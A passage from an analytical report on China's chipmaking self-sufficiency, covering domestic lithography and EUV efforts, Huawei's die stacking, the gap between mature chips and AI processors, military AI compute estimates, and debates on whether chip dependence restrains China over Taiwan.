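Chemicals are probably a more urgent problem, because factories use them up. Tom's Hardware describes Chinese patent filings for tin-based photoresists similar to JSR's, but making a resist pure and consistent enough for volume production is much harder than patenting one. There is no public evidence that SMIC could switch its most demanding layers to Chinese resists at short notice.

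### China's own DUV scanners

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making immersion scanners. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified the company as Aishengna, which has taken in teams from leading Chinese lithography startups. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* reported that Aishengna aims to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and will deliver the first to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

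The news came a month after AI Futures Project forecast that China would not produce immersion scanners on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right, though ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the news as an embarrassment for the forecasters. Five machines a year is not commercial scale, and a source told Reuters that Aishengna's scanner needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's, according to a story carried by Euronext.

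For AI processors, the precision of Chinese scanners may matter more than their number. If each wafer needs 50 exposures on an immersion scanner, and a scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour around the clock, SMIC would need about 28 scanners to process 60,000 wafers a month. At 20 machines a year, China could replace those 28 in under 18 months if its scanners were as fast and precise as ASML's. Replacing all 180 imported machines would take nine years.

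Chinese-made lithography scanners are probably not nearly precise enough yet to make high-end processor dies. SMIC began testing one from another Chinese company, Yuliangsheng, in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's largest chipmaker testing first homegrown immersion DUV litho tool* reports that the scanner is designed for 28 nm-class chips but could make 7 nm or even 5 nm chips with repeated patterning. A later Tom's Hardware article compares the machine with an ASML model from 2008, and estimates that even if SMIC gets it working at 28 nm by 2027, going below 10 nm would require a redesigned scanner and several more years. The later assessment is more convincing, because each additional exposure leaves less room for alignment errors.

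Scanners that work only at 28 nm would still help, because SMIC could use them for ordinary chips and move some of its ASML machines to the advanced lines.

### How long the lines would run without foreign supply or servicing

There is no reliable public figure for this. In a full cut-off, every supplying country would stop sending machines, spare parts, chemicals, software updates and engineers at the same time. No Chinese chipmaker has experienced that, but several have lost part of their foreign support.

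- In October 2018 the United States put the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua (JHICC) on the Entity List, shortly before it was due to start volume production. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and the project stalled within months.
- In October 2022 American toolmakers also withdrew staff from YMTC, which was already producing flash memory in volume. It kept its lines running.
- SMIC lost access to American tools and support for its most advanced lines under the same 2022 rules. It has since expanded those lines and introduced N+3.
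- Huawei lost access to Western design software and went on to release several generations of phone chips designed with Chinese tools.

These cases suggest that a factory with working lines and experienced staff can cope with a partial cut-off, while one that is still starting up may not. They don't show that SMIC could manage without ASML and SMIC's Japanese suppliers, which continued to do business with China after 2022. Patel and colleagues also found that Japan and the Netherlands often followed new US controls about six months late, if at all, which gave Chinese companies time to order years' worth of equipment.

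The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would come closer to testing whether China can manage without foreign machines. It would ban the sale and servicing of immersion DUV machines throughout China, and it names SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC as restricted companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Peter Wennink, a former chief executive of ASML, has said the company can service most of its machines in China, but not with American spare parts. That is a serious limitation because ASML's American subsidiary Cymer makes lasers for its DUV scanners.

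If outside supply stopped, imported photoresist could become a problem first, because it keeps for months rather than years, unless Chinese suppliers could replace it. Lasers and other parts that wear out could be replaced until the stock of spares was gone. Scanners would also drift out of alignment, and local engineers would have to correct them without ASML's help. The drift would affect production of 7 nm-class chips sooner than production of ordinary chips, which needs much less precise alignment.

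SMIC could slow the decline by taking parts, or whole scanners, from lines that make ordinary chips. If its advanced lines need only a few dozen of the 180 or so machines that China imported, the rest are a large reserve, although not all of them will be good enough. Smugglers and dealers in used equipment could also supply some parts. A gradual decline therefore seems more likely than a sudden stop, and the advanced lines could probably run for at least some months. Whether they could run for several years depends on stocks of parts and chemicals that neither SMIC nor the Chinese government has disclosed.

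### The EUV effort

EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of DUV's, so they can print in one exposure patterns that take SMIC several steps. They are much harder to build. In ASML's design, a laser hits tiny drops of molten tin to produce the light. Because glass and air absorb that light, a series of extremely smooth mirrors guides it through a vacuum.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. According to TechRepublic's summary, *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), the team finished the machine in early 2025, and it could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) says the team used parts from older ASML machines. The government wants working chips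 from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The copy of the Reuters story on SemiWiki adds that the team was struggling to match the precision of Western optics. James's August 2026 review of China's chipmaking tools still described the prototype as having made no chips.

If the prototype makes its first working chips in 2030, volume production would probably come several years later. A factory also needs the machine to print quickly, run reliably for months and line up each layer with the last, and China would then have to build enough machines.

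A second project became public in October 2026, when the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype of an EUV light source. It produces 15 watts, and the company says 90% of its components are Chinese (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. All else being equal, a scanner with a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose each wafer as one with a 250-watt source. The company expects to be ready for commercial use in three to five years, but it has not yet shown a complete scanner.

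Experts quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China will have a commercially useful EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks the EUV announcement may be partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He says China also announced a DUV scanner some years ago, and he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production. Sceptics have sometimes underestimated China's progress, and few analysts expected an EUV prototype as early as 2025. But neither project is likely to provide dies for AI processors before 2030, and Epoch AI also expects SMIC to work without EUV until then.

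### Stacking logic dies

Huawei plans to get around the lack of EUV by stacking circuits. Its technique, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, copper to copper, as in Huawei's custom HBM. The transistors stay the same size, but nearly twice as many fit in the same area. Some signals also travel a much shorter distance, because they can cross directly to the other die instead of running along the surface of one. For its first folded phone chip, in 2026, Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed.

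Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend until the 990 in 2030. Yield is one reason for the delay. As with the HBM, a factory that bonds whole wafers cannot discard bad dies first, so the yield of a two-die stack is *Y*², before any bonding failures. At the defect density used above, the results are:

| Die | Area | Yield of one die | Yield of a two-die stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
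| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
| Largest printable die | 800 mm² | 12% | under 2% |

A factory could test dies and bond only the good ones, but it would then have to place each die individually with extreme precision. Heat is another problem, because the heat from one die has to escape through or around the other, and an AI processor uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Huawei intends to practise on three more generations of phone chips, which it sells by the tens of millions, before trying this on an Ascend.

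China can still import most of the necessary bonding machines, and Naura introduced a Chinese one in March 2026. Chinese demand seems to be growing fast. China's share of sales at the Dutch bonding-machine maker Besi rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Stacking three or more layers would be harder because it also requires the restricted machines that make vertical connections. Huawei would also need new design software, of which researchers at Peking University have built a prototype, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

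Huawei says stacking will give it the density of a 1.4 nm-class process by 2031. It calculates that density by counting the transistors in all the layers but dividing by the area of only one. By the same method, AMD's MI450X, a stacked AI processor made by TSMC, would have over 50% more transistors per square millimetre in 2026 than Ahmad and Wagner expect from Huawei in 2031. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack much denser dies in 2028, two years before Huawei's first folded Ascend.

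LogicFolding could make Huawei's processors considerably better, but China would still need imported scanners to make them. Each folded processor needs at least twice as much printed silicon for the same footprint, and SMIC would have to print all of it with DUV scanners. Unless yields improve a lot, Huawei would need more scanner time for each processor than it does now.

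## The gap between ordinary chips and AI processors

By most recent estimates, China supplies about a third of the chips it needs. That figure is an average across ordinary chips, where China is strong, and the parts of an AI processor, where it is very weak.

Mature chips, those made at 28 nm or older nodes, control motors, charge batteries, read sensors and drive screens. They made up 88% of the chips sold worldwide in 2023 but only 40% of the value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). A country can therefore make most of the chips it uses by number and still import most of them by value.

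### Self-supply by type of chip

Estimates of the national rate come from the newspaper Nikkei, cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026), and from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, cited in a draft prospectus from the chipmaker Nexchip (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's estimate for 7 nm-class chips. There seems to be no published rate for mature chips or HBM, so the table gives upper limits calculated from other figures.

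| Chips | Share of China's needs met at home | Based on | Foreign-owned plants in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% in 2024 | Nikkei | Not counted |
| All | 30% in 2025 | Frost & Sullivan | Probably counted |
| Mature | At most 46% by value in 2025 | Frost & Sullivan | Probably counted |
| 7 nm-class | 8% in 2025 | Goldman Sachs | None make these chips |
| HBM for Ascends | At most 27% in 2026 | Epoch AI | Not counted |

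China's share of its own chip supply looks much larger when foreign-owned plants are counted. In 2020, plants in China made 15.9% of the chips the country bought, but Chinese companies made only 5.9%, according to the Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan’s “Silicon Shield”* (2022). Frost & Sullivan's figure for that year is 16.6%, so it probably includes the foreign plants. Nikkei's rate is higher than Frost & Sullivan's, even though it uses a narrower definition and covers an earlier year. Nikkei may be counting chips that Chinese companies design but TSMC makes, which China would lose if Taiwan's plants stopped.

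Frost & Sullivan values all the chips China bought in 2025 at $246 billion, including $160 billion of mature ones. If China made 30% of the total, or $74 billion, its chips could supply at most 46% of the mature market, and only if all of them were mature. If mature chips were only 40% of the Chinese market, as they were worldwide in 2023, the maximum would be 75%.

China could make far more of the mature chips it uses than it does now. Hutcheson, in *China's IC Market Flooding*, puts the maximum at almost 100% of demand, presumably meaning Chinese demand. Exports explain little of the difference, at least for SMIC, which earned 90.8% of its revenue in China in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Chinese buyers still mostly choose foreign chips that Chinese plants could replace, though replacing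 some of them would require new designs and long testing.

Estimates of China's share of the world's mature chips range from a quarter to a half. TrendForce put it at 34% of output in 2024, while the industry association SEMI China put it at 25% of capacity that year and expects 42% by 2028. Particle.news' *AI Buildout Supercharges China’s Chip Industry at Semicon China* gives SEMI China's 2026 figure as 37% and says it covers only 22–40 nm. CSIS estimates about half. The share is rising because Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of the new mature capacity on 12-inch wafers, according to TrendForce.

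The OECD's *The chip landscape* compares types of chip on the same basis. It counts all plants in a country, including foreign-owned ones, and separates mature from advanced logic at 20 nm. The table gives capacity in September 2025, in millions of 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month.

| Type | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature logic | China, 4.23 | Taiwan, 2.48 | Japan, 1.24 |
| Advanced logic | Taiwan, 1.55 | United States, 0.84 | China, 0.39 |
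| Ordinary memory | South Korea, 4.58 | China, 2.37 | Japan, 2.21 |

China has 11 times as much capacity for mature logic as for advanced logic, while Taiwan has only 1.6 times as much. China's memory figure includes large plants that belong to Samsung and SK Hynix, so Chinese companies have considerably less than 2.37 million. Across all types of chip, China had about 19% of world capacity at the end of 2023, but Chinese companies owned only 11%, according to the research firm Knometa, cited in SemiMedia.

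Goldman expects China's domestic supply of 7 nm-class chips to grow by 46% a year and reach 410,000 wafers a month in 2035, when it would meet 66% of demand. That growth rate implies only about 10,000 wafers a month in 2025, whereas Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity at 45,000 by the end of that year. Goldman may be counting only working dies, converted into wafers. It puts SMIC's yield at 23% in 2026, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026), and 23% of 45,000 is about 10,000. If so, reaching the 75% yield that Goldman expects in 2035 would more than triple supply without new machines. Even 45,000 wafers would be only about 5% of world capacity, which SEMI (2025) put at 850,000 for 2024.

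Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 240,000 processors with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 and 510,000 with foreign HBM. Chinese HBM would make up 27% of the total, measured in gigabytes. That is an upper limit, and the true share is probably much lower because CXMT had barely begun production by the autumn. Goldman thinks CXMT could meet 40% of Chinese demand for HBM by 2028.

### What carries over from mature chips

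Some experts say that up to 80% of the technology at one node carries over to the next, according to the Congressional Research Service. If that held from 28 nm to 14 nm and again from 14 nm to 7 nm, up to 64% of the technology at 28 nm would carry over to 7 nm. But a factory needs all of the technology, so the missing technology matters more than the overlap.

Money is the easiest resource to move from ordinary chips to AI processors. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that high DRAM prices helped CXMT increase its revenue more than sevenfold in a year, to 118.7 billion yuan. Both companies can spend this money on harder products. Engineers who have learned to keep a 28 nm line clean and find the causes of defects can use those skills at 7 nm.

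Mature lines help more directly with packaging. They can make the silicon interposers that connect processor dies to HBM, and small capacitors that steady the power supply, as Liang (2026) describes in *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging*. China has plenty of such lines.

Some tools also carry over from ordinary chips to AI processors. Chinese companies supplied 35% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China in 2025, and 40% of the machines for etching and thin films, according to CSIS, which thinks most of this equipment went to mature lines. A toolmaker improves its machines by seeing how they perform in a working factory. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) describes the lack of close feedback from factories as the main barrier to using Chinese tools at advanced nodes.

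Lithography carries over much less, because repeated exposures need far more precise alignment. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) also names high-end measuring equipment as an area where China is still behind. Below 22 nm, factories also have to build transistors as upright fins instead of flat layers, which makes both design and production harder.

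A factory's yield on small, simple chips is also a poor predictor of its yield on large dies. At the defect density used earlier for SMIC, about 35% of the 400 mm² dies made for the Ascend 950 would work, compared with 97% of 10 mm² chips. A factory could therefore profit from small chips using a process that ruins most AI dies. Similarly, CXMT's ordinary DRAM business gives it cash and good memory circuits, but not the ability to stack twelve thin dies without breaking one.

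China could not easily convert its spare mature-chip capacity to AI processors in a crisis. Mature plants can switch between chips for cars, phones and factories, but making AI dies would require different machines. The OECD found that 96% of the plants that can make advanced logic make nothing else, while about three-quarters of mature-logic plants also make other types of chip.

### Weapons, vehicles and factories

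Pottinger writes in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* that the most advanced American weapons still run on chips of 28 nm and older. Chinese weapons probably need similar chips, since guidance, radar and radio depend more on reliability and heat tolerance than on transistor density. Many also use silicon carbide chips, which can handle high voltages, and China is a major producer of silicon carbide.

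Missiles would use very little of China's chipmaking capacity. If China built 10,000 missiles a year with 1,000 chips each, and an 8-inch wafer provided 3,000 chips, the missiles would need about 3,300 wafers, or roughly half an hour of China's mature-logic capacity. Getting the right types of chips is harder than getting enough of them, because a missile may need a few specialised parts, such as a fast converter for radar signals, that only one or two foreign companies make well.

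Vehicles need far more. A modern car can have as many as 1,500 chips, so 30 million cars a year would need up to 45 billion. At 3,000 chips a wafer, that is 1.25 million wafers a month, about 30% of China's mature-logic capacity. China also has large, separate production lines for power chips, so it could make nearly all the chips these cars need. But carmakers take a long time to approve a new chip, and one missing part can halt a factory, as happened in the Nexperia dispute. If foreign supplies stopped, carmakers in China could lose months of production while they tested replacements. Industrial machines use similar chips in smaller numbers.

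China's mature chip lines still rely on foreign inputs, though less than its advanced lines do. Nodes of 40 nm and below need immersion scanners, and the first five Chinese-made ones were still being tested in factories in July 2026, according to DIGITIMES. However, Frost & Sullivan reports that Chinese companies mostly make controllers at 55–180 nm and power-management chips at 110–180 nm. Factories can print these with older scanners, which are easier to maintain and replace. Bernstein estimates that China also meets about half of its demand for blank 12-inch silicon wafers, according to KrASIA's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026*.

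Pottinger adds that Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC have bought power supplies, vacuum systems and other subsystems from the United States, Japan and Europe. So by the strictest definition, China is not self-sufficient even in mature chips. But it could probably make enough of them for its weapons for years by closing some production lines and using their parts to keep the best-equipped ones running.

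### Phones and ordinary servers

A phone has more than a hundred mature chips and one advanced processor. China can make the mature chips in quantity, and SMIC already makes the processors for Huawei's phones. Making processors for every new phone sold in China would be much harder. If buyers wanted 250 million phones a year, all with 7 nm-class processors, SMIC would need about 69,000 wafers a month at the yield in Epoch AI's phone example. That exceeds SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2026, which Patel and colleagues estimated at 60,000 wafers a month.

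Servers need fewer but larger processors. Supplying four million servers a year with two 400 mm² dies each would take another 13,000 wafers a month if each wafer provided 50 working dies. China therefore could not supply both markets at today's standard, and the AI dies would need the same production lines.

This would be disruptive but not disastrous. People can keep their phones for another year or two, cheap phones can use processors from older nodes, and companies can run existing servers for longer. The government could also give telecoms networks priority. According to CSIS, it reportedly told operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

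### Running AI for the military

A large language model for military and government staff would need far fewer processors than a consumer service. The assumptions below are deliberately demanding:

- 500,000 people each make 100 requests a day.
- An average request has a 4,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer.
- Demand at the busiest time is three times the average.
- The model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and stores each in one byte.
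- An Ascend 950DT processes 3,000 prompt tokens a second or writes 500 answer tokens a second. These are 30% and 5% of what its rated speed would allow.

The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The staff make 50 million requests a day, with 200 billion prompt tokens and 50 billion answer tokens.
2. At the busiest time, that is 6.9 million prompt tokens and 1.7 million answer tokens a second.
3. Reading the prompts takes about 2,300 processors, and writing the answers takes about 3,500.
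4. A second, equally large site, in case an attack destroys the first, brings the total to about 12,000.

Memory does not change the result much. Eleven processors with 96 gigabytes each can hold one copy of the model, so 12,000 can hold hundreds of copies and the records of users' conversations.

Those 12,000 processors are 1.6% of the 750,000 Ascends with HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and 5% of the 240,000 with Chinese HBM. If CXMT's late start meant that only 24,000 had Chinese HBM, the military would need half of them. It could reduce that share to less than a third by using 950PRs, which have slower memory, to read the prompts.

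In a crisis the government could also take over processors already installed. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese companies had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China in spring 2026. The 12,000 processors are equivalent to 6,000 H100s, or 0.3% of that. Even if the military needed ten times as many, it could get them by taking over a small share of civilian data centres.

Drones, cameras and missiles usually run much smaller models on their own chips, because a weapon can't depend on a link to a data centre. Their processors need to be small and efficient, and some may be 7 nm-class. Making a million 100 mm² processors a year would take about 200 wafers a month at the defect density assumed for SMIC. DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) reports a similar pattern in industry, where China is concentrating on practical AI that domestic chips can handle.

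### Serving the public and training the best models

Chinese AI services process about 500 trillion tokens a day, 2,000 times as many as the military in the example. At the same speeds and with the same mix of prompts and answers, they would need about 12 million 950DTs, or 6 million H100-equivalents. That is about twice what ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies had, including hardware rented abroad. Real services must therefore be more efficient, probably because they use smaller models and reuse earlier calculations. The military estimate is likely too high for the same reason.

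China could not maintain its current consumer AI services on its own processors alone, which provided less than a third of the companies' computing power in spring 2026. A cut-off could also end their use of computing power rented overseas, which made up more than a third. Nvidia processors inside China would keep working, so the companies could still serve hundreds of millions of people, but with slower answers, smaller models or limits on use. They would have little capacity for growth.

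Training is the most demanding use. A cluster of 256,000 processors, the largest that Huawei's Liao Heng expects a company to need, would take most of a year's production of 950DTs. China could perhaps build one a year if it gave the cluster priority over almost everything else. The cluster would have about as much computing power as two days of Nvidia's output.

China could train capable models this way, but several companies would struggle to try different approaches at once, and leading American companies could run many more experiments.

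### Could China fight on its own chips?

These estimates suggest that China could fight a long war mostly with chips it makes itself, while falling further behind in frontier AI. China makes huge numbers of the chips that weapons need, and its military could run a large AI model on a tiny share of the country's processors. But if the Chinese military has designed its equipment around foreign chips, even sufficient domestic capacity would not help immediately.

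*Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022) identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies such as Nvidia, Xilinx and Intel. The study found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers. But these purchases came before the October 2022 US export controls and Huawei's current processors, so they are better evidence of what the military preferred than of what it could manage with now. The records also cover only public contracts, and the most sensitive weapons programmes are unlikely to buy their parts that way.

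Evidence from recovered hardware is much thinner, because China has not fought a major war in decades and foreign investigators have had few chances to take its weapons apart. Russia offers the closest comparison. Investigators found hundreds of types of Western components in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine, yet Russia has kept making missiles with chips from stockpiles and smugglers. China has a far larger chip industry than Russia and could also stockpile or smuggle the parts it can't replace with its own. A few boxes of specialised chips could supply a missile programme for a year, whereas an AI company needs hundreds of thousands of processors.

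Losing access to the foreign chips used in its weapons is therefore more likely to cause delays and shortages of particular systems than to stop China from fighting. A bigger uncertainty is how much frontier AI will matter in war. If the best models become much better at breaking into networks or planning operations, a country that trains weaker ones could be at a serious disadvantage. China would have enough processors to run a model for its military, but the model might not be good enough.

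## Whether dependence on foreign chips restrains China over Taiwan

Even if China could fight a long war using mostly its own chips, it would lose a lot if foreign chips, machines and materials stopped arriving. Analysts disagree about whether the prospect of losing them deters Beijing from attacking Taiwan, and about whether US export controls make an attack more or less likely.

### The silicon shield and the theories behind it

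The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip plants protect the island from attack. It began as an argument about the United States. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) compares the chips to Kuwait's oil, which mattered so much that Washington would intervene to protect it. By 2021, McKinney writes, China needed Taiwan's chips too. According to Pottinger, a popular version of the idea in Taiwan is that China won't attack because damage to the plants would hurt its own economy as much as anyone's. McKinney proposes that Taiwan make that danger explicit by threatening to destroy its own chipmaking machines if China invades.

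If China made its own chips, that would weaken only the argument about China's own losses. American companies would need Taiwan just as much even if SMIC could make every chip China wanted.

The silicon shield idea rests on an old argument that trade keeps the peace by making war expensive. The political scientist Stephen Brooks argues that companies have spread production over so many countries that conquest is less profitable than it used to be. An invader who captures a factory gets one step of a process and still has to buy the other steps from abroad. Another political scientist, Dale Copeland, argues that expectations about future trade matter more than current trade. A country that depends heavily on imports has good reason to keep the peace while it expects them to continue, but if it expects to lose them, its dependence can become a reason to fight before it grows weaker.

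Japan in 1941 fits Copeland's theory. It bought most of its oil from the United States, lost that supply to an embargo, and seized the oilfields of what is now Indonesia. But Japan could pump the oil it captured, while China would still need foreign suppliers to run a captured chip plant. A Council on Foreign Relations article uses similar reasoning to argue that mutual dependence on chips and rare earths has made Washington and Beijing more anxious.

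There is good statistical evidence that trade in general reduces conflict. Friendly countries tend to trade more, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. Feng, Huang and Li, in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, avoid this problem by using improvements in air transport between 1962 and 2014, which increased trade much more between some pairs of countries than others for largely non-political reasons. Doubling trade reduced the probability of military conflict by roughly 30%, according to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, and the effect was largest in East and Southeast Asia. If two countries had a 2% chance of conflict in a given year, doubling their trade would lower it to about 1.4%. But this is an average over many disputes, few of which resemble the one over Taiwan.

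A simple comparison helps to show where the analysts differ. Force would look better to Beijing than waiting if

*U* + *P* + *G* > *W* + *L*

- *U* is the value to Beijing of taking Taiwan now rather than later or never.
- *P* is what Taiwan's chip plants would be worth to China after capture.
- *G* is what China would gain from a setback to American AI.
- *W* is the cost of war apart from chips, including deaths, other sanctions and the risk of defeat.
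- *L* is the value of the foreign chips, machines and materials that China would have received in peacetime and could not replace.

*L* is smaller if China can supply itself or expects to be cut off anyway. Suppose foreign supplies are worth $50 billion a year to China and a war would stop them. If Beijing thinks there is an even chance that Washington will stop them even if there is no war, the expected loss from a war is $25 billion a year. If Chinese factories could also replace 40% of the supplies, the expected loss would fall to $15 billion.

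### Plants that an invader could not run

In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that China's dependence on foreign inputs restrains it over Taiwan, and that what countries trade matters more than how much. Russia's large trade with Europe did not stop it from invading Ukraine, and it redirected its energy exports after 2022 without too much disruption. An advanced chip plant needs inputs that only one or two companies can supply, and China would not capture those companies by taking Taiwan.

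TSMC's most advanced lines use ASML's EUV machines, which contain German light sources and optics. The design software is mostly American, and many of the chemicals are Japanese. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the machines remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force". Pham and Scholten call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation of interlocked shields. They say TSMC's plants would be a reason to invade if the company could make chips using only Taiwanese inputs.

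In the comparison above, they think *P* is close to zero and *L* is large. Each step towards self-supply reduces *L*, and therefore the harm an attack would do to China. *P* would take much longer to change. SMIC might learn to run its own DUV lines without ASML, but China would have to maintain EUV machines to run TSMC's best lines, and it is still years from being able to build those machines. China could therefore stop fearing the loss of Taiwan's plants years before it could use them.

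The argument draws on Pham and Scholten's academic study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which covers all international crises and whether they escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers record the conditions present in each case and look for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome. Pham and Scholten found that complex supply chains on the whole promote peace, and that moving production back home can unintentionally weaken it. In a conference version, *Complex Global Value Chains and Economic Interdependence* (2023), they explain that they build on earlier work by measuring the foreign inputs in traded goods. This distinguishes chips, which depend on many suppliers in other countries, from wheat of the same value.

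This is useful support but well short of proof. The method finds patterns but does not estimate how much supply chains reduce the risk of war. Because the study starts with crises that had already begun, it provides little evidence on whether supply chains prevent crises. It includes a case study of Taiwan's chips to illustrate the mechanism, but the case cannot test it because no country has ever attacked a major chip producer.

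Other researchers disagree about whether trade in strategic goods affects conflict differently from other trade. A 188-country study in *Global Transformations and Türkiye* found that countries with shared supply chains have fewer conflicts, regardless of the sector. If that is right, choke points may do little to prevent conflict beyond what shared production already does. *Microchips and sneakers* argues that strategic trade can stop reducing the risk of war when the weaker country gets better at turning its gains into military power, because neither side can credibly promise to keep the existing peace. That would be a reason to restrict chip sales to China even if most trade makes war less likely.

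*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) more directly challenges the assumption that suppliers would abandon the plants. It describes how China might take control of the plants without invading. In its scenario, set in 2027, three months of live-fire exercises scare shippers and insurers away from Taiwan, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese buyers with state credit then offer to buy 51% of the company, and Beijing promises safe passage if Taipei accepts. The plants are undamaged, and American companies still need the chips. Washington could try to ban the supply of new tools, but many American and allied companies would oppose a ban that threatened their own chip supply.

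Collins and Erickson consider this unlikely, because Taiwan's government could give itself a veto over the sale, and TSMC's engineers could leave or do their work badly. But the scenario shows that the threat to stop supplying the plants is weak if a takeover leaves them running, since carrying it out would then do everyone serious harm. The Netherlands and Japan would lose little by refusing to supply plants wrecked in an invasion. Pham and Scholten reply that disruption in Taiwan would spread so widely that other countries would have strong reasons to act against China early. They add that those countries must make clear in advance what would trigger retaliation, which is difficult when China can increase the pressure in small steps.

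### Whether denying China chips gives it a reason to attack

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that export controls are changing China's incentives for the worse. The less China can buy from Taiwan, the less it loses if production there stops. American AI companies still depend on Taiwan for nearly all their best processors, so they would lose much more. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they might see an attack as a way to both achieve unification and slow the Americans down.

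This incentive would be strongest before American companies have other suppliers. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. After that, an attack would do less damage to American AI. RealClearPolicy's *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'* (2022) acknowledged that moving TSMC's production abroad might tempt China to invade in the short term. It still recommended moving production soon, because the military balance would probably keep shifting in China's favour.

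The move now has much more financial backing. A January 2026 US–Taiwan agreement includes a $250 billion Taiwanese investment package and a $250 billion credit guarantee, according to *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* (Messingschlager, 2026). If this speeds up construction in the United States, it will shorten the dangerous period, but it would also give Beijing less time to act.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that several political dates fall in the same period. Xi has ordered the military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, though this does not mean he has decided to attack. The Communist Party holds its next congress late in 2027, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also give reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy, corruption in the military and the possibility that Beijing thinks American talk of human-level AI is overblown.

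China's gain from stopping Taiwan's plants might also come too slowly to justify a war, because processors already installed would keep running. Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million H100s, while Chinese companies had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China in the spring. At its 2026 rate of production, Huawei would need about 24 years to make up the difference. Nvidia sells to customers worldwide, but American companies also have processors from earlier years and from other suppliers.

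Waiting for Huawei to grow would not necessarily help China. Even if Huawei's factories kept running without foreign support, Epoch AI's projections imply that its output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of Nvidia's in 2028. Stopping Taiwan's plants would therefore slow American AI, but China would not pull ahead for a long time. Chinese leaders might still find that attractive if they believed the next few years would be decisive.

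China also has more to lose than a comparison of AI processors suggests, because its phone makers, and probably Huawei, still rely on TSMC for other chips.

Pham and Scholten agree with Powers-Riggs and Bresnick that China loses less from a stoppage as it supplies more of its own needs, but they disagree about the effect of export controls in the meantime. Pham and Scholten think China's dependence on Western machines and software still restrains it, and that narrow controls with clear conditions for lifting them would preserve this restraint. They think broad controls weaken it gradually by speeding up China's self-supply. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the danger is more immediate, because a China without access to the best processors already has less to lose and more reason to fear falling behind.

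Powers-Riggs and Bresnick disagree with Pham and Scholten partly because they are discussing different goods. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write about finished AI processors, the best of which the United States withholds. Pham and Scholten focus on what goes into making chips, much of which China can still buy. A war couldn't cut China off from processors it is already denied, but it could end the servicing of its DUV scanners. Both arguments could therefore be right. The ban on Nvidia's best processors may make an attack slightly more attractive, while the need for ASML's engineers makes it less so.

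Pham and Scholten's case for narrower controls also depends on their assumption that the risk of war is spread over many years. They accept that someone who expects the greatest danger soon might prefer to keep America's technological lead now.

### Whether unification outweighs chips

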